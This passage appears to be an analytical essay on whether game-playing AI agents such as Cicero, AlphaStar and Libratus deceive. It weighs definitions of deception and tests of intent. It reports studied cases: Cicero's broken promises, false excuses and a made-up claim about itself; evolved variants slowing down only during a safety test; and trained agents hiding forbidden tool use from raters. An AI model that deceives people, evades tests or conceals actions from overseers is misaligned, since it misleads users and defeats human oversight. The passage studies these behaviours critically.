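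A defender that always responds to the feint is easier to classify, because it goes to the wrong place every time and its false response is therefore systematic on any reading. The causal account also requires the defender to be ready to act differently on seeing the truth. A program that kept marching west with the eastern attack in plain view would have no belief about the target, so nobody could deceive it about that.

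These agents' human opponents fall between the two descriptions. The professionals who could study Libratus's hands each evening came closest to knowing the correct odds. AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net had only the expectations they had formed by playing other people.

An opponent's expectations could be wrong without making them lose more games. Suppose people feint in 20% of such attacks and an agent at equilibrium feints in 40%. An opponent who has played only people will expect a real attack 80% of the time and always respond. The agent still wins its usual 52% of games. The opponent's estimate is off by 20 points, but the agent neither created that error nor gains from it. If the agent feinted every time, it would win 70%, and the case for calling this deception would be much stronger.

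If Zijlstra's description is right, his case is of this second kind, because Diplodocus profited from a signal that usually means cooperation between people. On the functional account, that could be enough to count as deception, whatever Diplodocus was planning when it gave the orders.

### Is it just good play?

Poker players don't usually accuse each other of dishonesty for bluffing. The rules allow it, experienced opponents expect it, and a bet is not an assertion that the player holds good cards. On this view, such play is an ordinary skill, and calling it deception wrongly makes it sound like a vice.

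Some definitions of lying support part of this argument. The psychologist Aldert Vrij counts an attempt to create a false belief as a lie only if it is made "without forewarning", and anyone who sits down to play poker has been warned in a general way. Carson discusses two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their highest price and know this about each other. He concludes that their statements are not lies, because neither negotiator is vouching for their truth.

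But these arguments concern lying, and neither a feint nor the packed bag that fools the thief is a lie, because neither contains a statement. The rules of a game don't settle the matter either, since they separate fair from unfair ways of misleading someone. In football, players sometimes dive, pretending that an opponent has fouled them. *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans* (David, Condon and colleagues, 2011), a biology paper, treats diving as deceptive signalling and found that players did it less when they had more to lose by it. Diving breaks the rules and a dribbler's feint does not, but both work by making someone misjudge what is happening.

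Consent can make an act acceptable without changing what the act is. A punch is still a punch when the boxer has agreed to be hit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what deception is from the question of when it is wrong, and its moral questions include whether deceiving is sometimes permissible or even obligatory. If permission stopped an act from being deception, a permitted deception would be a contradiction.

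Expecting feints, unlike permitting them, can prevent a false belief. An opponent who knows exactly how often an agent feints may have no false belief. Knowing only that poker players bluff helps much less, because the opponent must still guess how often this player does. The argument that feints are part of ordinary play is therefore strongest for well-informed opponents, such as Libratus's, and weakest for people who don't know they are facing a program.

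### What would show intention in a network

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies the guaranteed-outcome test to a trained game agent. In the video game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers had found that an agent trained on such levels kept running to the end even when they placed the coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behaviour, so on this test it was not running to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which is evidence that it was acting to get the coin.

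The test also answers the objection that an agent trained only to win can't intend anything about its opponent. Ward and colleagues count the necessary means to a goal as intended. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans, because it wouldn't fetch them if it already had some. Similarly, an agent could intend to draw the enemy's army west as a step toward winning. Side effects don't count as intended. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, and destroys a neighbour's car with it, doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. Likewise, an agent that sends out a squad to scout, and happens to draw an army away, wouldn't intend to draw it away.

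To test whether the agent sent the squad as a feint, researchers could restart the game from just before the squad leaves, with the enemy's army already in the west and held there. If the agent then attacked in the east without sending the squad, it probably sent the squad in the original game partly to draw the army away.

This test could mislead if the squad stayed at home simply because an army now blocked its path, so the army would have to be placed away from the squad's route. Ward and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4, which translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, mentioning the explosive changed how GPT-4 read the request.

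An agent may also have several reasons for one move. If the squad both distracts the enemy and scouts, the agent might still send it when the distraction is no longer needed. The researchers would then have to guarantee the scouting information too.

The test works best on agents that adapt well to any change in the game, which Ward and colleagues assume in order to link behaviour to intention. Libratus comes fairly close because it recomputes its strategy during play, so its developers could fix the opponent's reply and see whether the bluff disappears. AlphaStar's network was frozen, so it could still send the squad when doing so no longer had any use. Retraining AlphaStar with the enemy's army held in the west would show whether training had rewarded the distraction, but the retrained network would no longer be the one that made the move.

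Probes like those used on OpenAI Five test another condition. They could show that the agent does not expect to attack in the west, but not that it sent the squad to influence the enemy. Masking, as in the experiment with the fallen blocker, provides the evidence about the opponent that the functional account needs, but no evidence about the agent's reasons.

A more direct test would combine the two methods. Researchers would look for activity in the agent's network that predicts where the enemy's army will go, then alter that activity so that the network predicts no response to the squad. If the agent then kept the squad at home, its prediction of the enemy's reaction was guiding the move. Park and colleagues describe a similar experiment on a language model, which Zou, Phan and others made more or less truthful by adding to or subtracting from its internal activity.

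How much the guaranteed-outcome test would add depends on what a belief is. Park and colleagues write that some philosophers take having beliefs and desires to mean being disposed to act in certain ways, while others also require internal representations that play the right role. The test would largely satisfy the first group, but the second would also want the evidence from inside the network.

The table gives each account's verdict on the three cases, and on an opponent who knows how often the agent misleads.

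| Account | Feint | Bluff | Hider's shelter | Opponent with correct odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (Mahon, Carson) | Deception if the agent intended the false belief | Deception on the same condition | Not deception, since nobody forms a false belief | Unclear, since it depends on how much confidence counts as belief |
| Functional (animal signalling) | Deception if such moves usually precede a real attack and the response helps the agent | Deception if most such bets are strong and the fold helps the agent | Not deception, since the signal is true | Can still be deception when the signal is false |
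| Park and colleagues | Deception if it regularly produces false beliefs | Deception on the same condition | Not deception | Deception if "systematic" means recurring, but not if it means wrong on average |
| Causal games (Ward and co-authors) | Deception if the agent would drop the decoy once the response was certain | Deception if the agent would stop betting once the fold was certain | Not deception, although hiders intend to stay unseen | Deception whenever the opponent acts on the wrong possibility |

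## What the cases show about deception by AI systems

A feint or a bluff, even if it counts as deception, happens in a game whose players expect to be misled. Park and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from such cases. They list more than a dozen AI systems that learned to mislead others, and argue that training a system to achieve a goal can produce deception its developers never asked for. They extend this argument to chatbots, fraud and the loss of human control, and recommend that regulators treat every AI system capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk", including special-purpose systems such as Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program.

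### Four claims in one argument

The argument combines four claims, and a case can support one of them strongly and another hardly at all.

| Claim | Best support from games | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agents misled their opponents | The blocker that made a runner fall by lying down, and Cicero's messages | Many other cases, such as AlphaStar's feint, rest on a remark |
| The reward for winning taught them to | Agents that trained without human games, such as DeepNash and the Dota 2 duelling bot | Few developers counted the tactic before and after training |
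| Nobody intended it | Cicero, which Meta trained to be honest | Developers of poker and Stratego programs expect bluffs |
| The same will happen in other systems and settings | None | Each agent can play only its own game |

In Stratego, DeepNash bluffed by moving a Scout as if it were a strong piece. It had no human play to copy, so reward was enough to produce the bluff, though developers would want a Stratego program to bluff.

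Two of Park and colleagues' other examples come closer to unintended deception. In 2017, a Meta team trained a system to bargain with people over a set of items. It learned to feign interest in items it had no use for, so it could later appear to compromise by giving them up. The developers wrote that it learned this "without any explicit human design". In the other example, researchers ran a simulated evolution and used a test to remove variants that multiplied too fast. Variants evolved that multiplied slowly during the test and fast at other times. Both examples are grade 2.

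### How Cicero was meant to stay honest

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program, is the strongest case for unintended deception because its developers tried to prevent lying and said they had largely succeeded. It negotiates with six other players through private messages. Bakhtin (2022), Meta's paper on the program, describes a strategy engine joined to a language model. The engine predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then searches for plans that would benefit both Cicero and the player it is talking to. The language model turns those plans into messages.

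The blog post *We need to talk about Cicero* explains how Cicero's planning is linked to its dialogue through what Meta calls an intent. An intent lists the moves that Cicero and its partner would most likely make if they exchanged no more messages, and Cicero updates it after every message. Cicero learned to infer intents from 125,261 online games between people, 40,408 of which included messages. In 40 anonymous league games, it scored more than twice the human average.

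To keep Cicero honest, Meta trained its language model on a "truthful" subset of the human games and made its messages reflect the moves it planned at the time. Meta's paper calls Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally.

### What Cicero did

Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and found many deceptive messages that Meta's paper had not reported. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another exchange, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterward proposed to Germany that they attack England.

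Meta responds that Cicero changes its plans. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the developers' account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy professional who worked with the team, added that Cicero lied only by accident.

This explanation fits the troop-free area well but is strained for the North Sea, where Cicero would have had to drop its plan with Germany, sincerely adopt one with England, and then return to the first. *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible, since Cicero replans after every message, but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. If Meta logged Cicero's intents, the intent behind the message to England would settle the question. Cicero changed its mind twice if that intent included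 defending England, and Meta's honesty mechanism failed if it included the German invasion.

Even when the mechanism works, it ties each message only to the agent's plan at the time of sending, and a promise is useful only if the plan lasts. An agent that replans constantly can break many promises that were sincere when it made them.

The mechanism also covers only statements about moves, so it did not apply to a false claim Cicero made about itself. After Cicero went offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

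### Silence and excuses

Markus Zijlstra, the expert whom Diplodocus attacked after signaling friendship, described a subtler behavior in Cicero to Dharna and colleagues. When Cicero planned something a player would dislike, it generated candidate messages that were honest about the plan. A second filter, which checked whether messages were strategically useful, rejected them all, so Cicero sent nothing.

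Cicero's silence is concealment, and it was partly intended. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reports that Meta trained Cicero to withhold information that would put it at a disadvantage. An opponent who knew this habit could treat silence as a warning of an attack, but Cicero played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to learn it.

After the hostile move, Cicero often apologized, writing that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says that players often accepted the excuse and kept working with Cicero, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them twice. He presumes the excuse came from the training data, because people say this after a silence.

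Cicero's misleading messages therefore probably have several sources. The broken promises could come from replanning and the excuses from imitation, while the silences come from a filter that Meta designed. This supports the claim that honesty training can leave a system with ways to mislead people. It is much weaker evidence that the reward for winning taught Cicero to lie.

Later research also casts doubt on how much the lies helped. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports two dozen games between Cicero and people, totalling over 200 player-hours. Cicero usually won, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a program. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Cicero's score did not change significantly when the researchers stopped it from sending messages or allowed it to send only basic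 strategic information.

Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The restricted games make it less likely that deception helped, but they can't rule it out because they removed the honest messages along with the misleading ones. A better test would restart the game many times from the message to England and leave out only that message in half of the runs.

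### A game that pays for misleading

Some critics see nothing alarming in these cases because games such as poker reward misleading play. *We need to talk about Cicero* calls lying in such a game banal at worst and rational at best. It argues that a taboo on all deception can make developers less candid, and suggests that this may have contributed to Meta's talk of changed minds.

This objection weakens the claim that nobody intended the behaviour, at least for poker and Stratego. But many tasks outside games have a similar reward, which depends on how an audience responds and not on whether it was told the truth. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to compete for simulated audiences. In the sales task, sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14.0%. In the election task, vote share rose 4.9% and disinformation rose 22.3%. On simulated social media, engagement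 rose 7.5% and disinformation rose 188.6%. The models behaved this way even when instructed to stay truthful.

Nobody asked for the false advertising, so these results are better evidence of unintended deception than a poker bluff is. They also show how developers can encourage deception without noticing, by rewarding sales and relying on an instruction to keep the system honest.

### Copied tactics and chosen anecdotes

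If a game agent trains without human games, its tricks can't come from imitating people. Researchers can't rule out imitation this way for a language model, because it learns from text that people wrote, including their lies. Goff told Vice that Cicero's language model had to overcome the "density of human lying" in its training data before it played well. For language models, the useful comparison is how often a model deceives before and after training on a reward.

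Collections of cases also favour striking stories. Dharna and colleagues took 16 of their anecdotes directly from the scientists involved, and mostly left out staged tests of manipulation. They conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. That may be true, but 26 chosen stories can't show it, because nobody knows how many projects they were drawn from.

One well-documented case is enough to show that training can produce deception, so the selection of cases matters much more for claims about how often this happens. The Peking University survey of AI deception makes the strongest claim, that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when conditions trigger it. To support that, researchers would have to count the systems that had the opportunity to deceive and stayed honest. Kuhn's poker is a small counterexample, because the opener can play perfectly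 without ever bluffing.

Researchers may also read too much into what they see. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers should avoid the same mistakes.

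Park and colleagues partly avoid the problem of reading too much into an AI system's behavior, since their definition of deception doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. But observers can also misdescribe what happened by reading too much into it. A definition of deception can't establish whether AlphaStar's opponent ever believed in the threat, because that depends on what the player was thinking. Controlled tests provide better evidence because researchers can state in advance what would count against their interpretation.

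### Training a language model on deception games

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, ran the most direct test of whether deception learned in games spreads beyond them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three games in which some players hide their role or a secret. In one, Werewolves, two werewolves pose as villagers, and the villagers vote each day on whom to execute.

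The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models, taken from 292 games. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, playing one seat alongside frozen copies of itself against Gemma-3-27B, which was much stronger at the start. The reward depended on whether its side won, with a penalty for malformed actions, and no judge scored what it said.

Its win rate on the training games rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and 81% after 180 rounds of reinforcement learning. Its win rate on three similar games it had never played rose from 39% to 40% after imitation and 54% after reinforcement learning.

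To see how the model deceived, He and colleagues had another model label the first model's speeches without knowing which training stage they came from. When the first model played a hidden role, it accused players it knew to be innocent in 22% of speeches after imitation and 40% after 240 rounds. Statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. Players can use the game record to disprove a false statement of fact, but usually not a suspicion.

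They then tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling. A partial lie here means concealing or dodging the problem. The table gives the percentage of conversations in each category.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
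| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Learning to win at deception games through reinforcement learning did not significantly change the share of these conversations in which the model was truthful, compared with imitation. The kind of deception did change, with evasion replacing false statements much as accusations had in the games. This isn't clearly an improvement, since a customer may find it harder to catch an evasion than a false statement.

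The experiment can't show that the deceptive roles caused the shift. The model also learned to play villagers, who gain by sharing what they know, and He and colleagues report no control model that went through the same training on games without deception. They could test this by training one copy only as werewolves and another only as villagers, then comparing the two on AI-LieDar. The AI-LieDar results also come from a single main training run, and one model both played the customer and judged the answers.

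The model's improvement at playing hidden roles did not carry over to a new opponent. Its win rate in those roles against Gemma rose from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4% after 180 rounds, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played, stayed at 37.5%. When it played on the majority side, whose job is to find the hidden players, it improved against both. The model had apparently learned what worked on Gemma, just as the adversary that lay down in front of the runner had learned what worked on one victim.

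*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents optimized only for winning in competitive settings drifted toward deception, and that deceptive strategies transferred between competitive environments better than honest ones. Honest agents could also win, but they had to use more intense rhetoric. Because the environments were all competitive, this transfer doesn't show that the agents would deceive when they had nothing to win.

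### How far a bad habit spreads

Studies of other training methods suggest that bad behavior spreads more readily between similar tasks. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared test prompts with the training data using the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If deception learned in games spreads the same way, a model trained on Werewolves should mislead more readily in a negotiation than in a coding task.

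*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that a fine-tuning mixture with only 1% misaligned samples was enough to produce dishonest behaviour. Those samples were direct examples of bad behaviour, whereas a game agent gets feedback only on whether it won.

Evidence on behaviour learned through reward alone is mixed. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that learned to cheat for reward through reinforcement learning. Its cheating generalized very little beyond seeking reward where that was fairly easy. The same post cites an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models trained in real coding environments became misaligned across all the evaluations. Those models were also trained on synthetic documents, which may explain the difference.

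### What game agents still add

Researchers can now test the behaviour of language models directly instead of inferring it from StarCraft II. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (November 2026) studied language-model agents in role-playing, online shopping and question answering with search. Some of the models already deceived in the first two tasks before reinforcement learning for task success. Afterwards, the deception rate was nearly 100% in all three. According to the paper, human raters rarely inspect everything an agent does, so an agent can gain from steps they don't see. In the search task, some agents hid their use of forbidden tools. The paper's training method brought deception close to zero without sacrificing task success.

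That is stronger evidence for the broad argument than any feint, because the agents misled the people checking their work. But the explanation is familiar from games. The rater has a limited view, like a player under fog of war, and the reward depends on what the rater sees.

Games also make lies easy to verify, since the program records every player's role. *Among Us* (2025) used a game of hidden impostors to evaluate 18 language models, and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. It also tested probes trained to recognize dishonesty on separate prompts that told a model to pretend to be dishonest. In the game, the probes scored above 95%, where guessing would score 50%. Such probes could be useful outside games, where no record shows who is lying.

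Language models that play games can also leave evidence of a plan. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote down lessons from its own games, including strategies for deceiving other players. The paper warns that the same procedure could produce deceptive prompts for use outside games, but does not test this.

Another advantage of small games is that researchers can calculate how much deception to expect. If a language model trained on Kuhn's poker bluffed twice as often as the second player does at equilibrium, against an opponent who punished it, reward for winning would not explain this well, and researchers could look for the cause in the model's earlier training.
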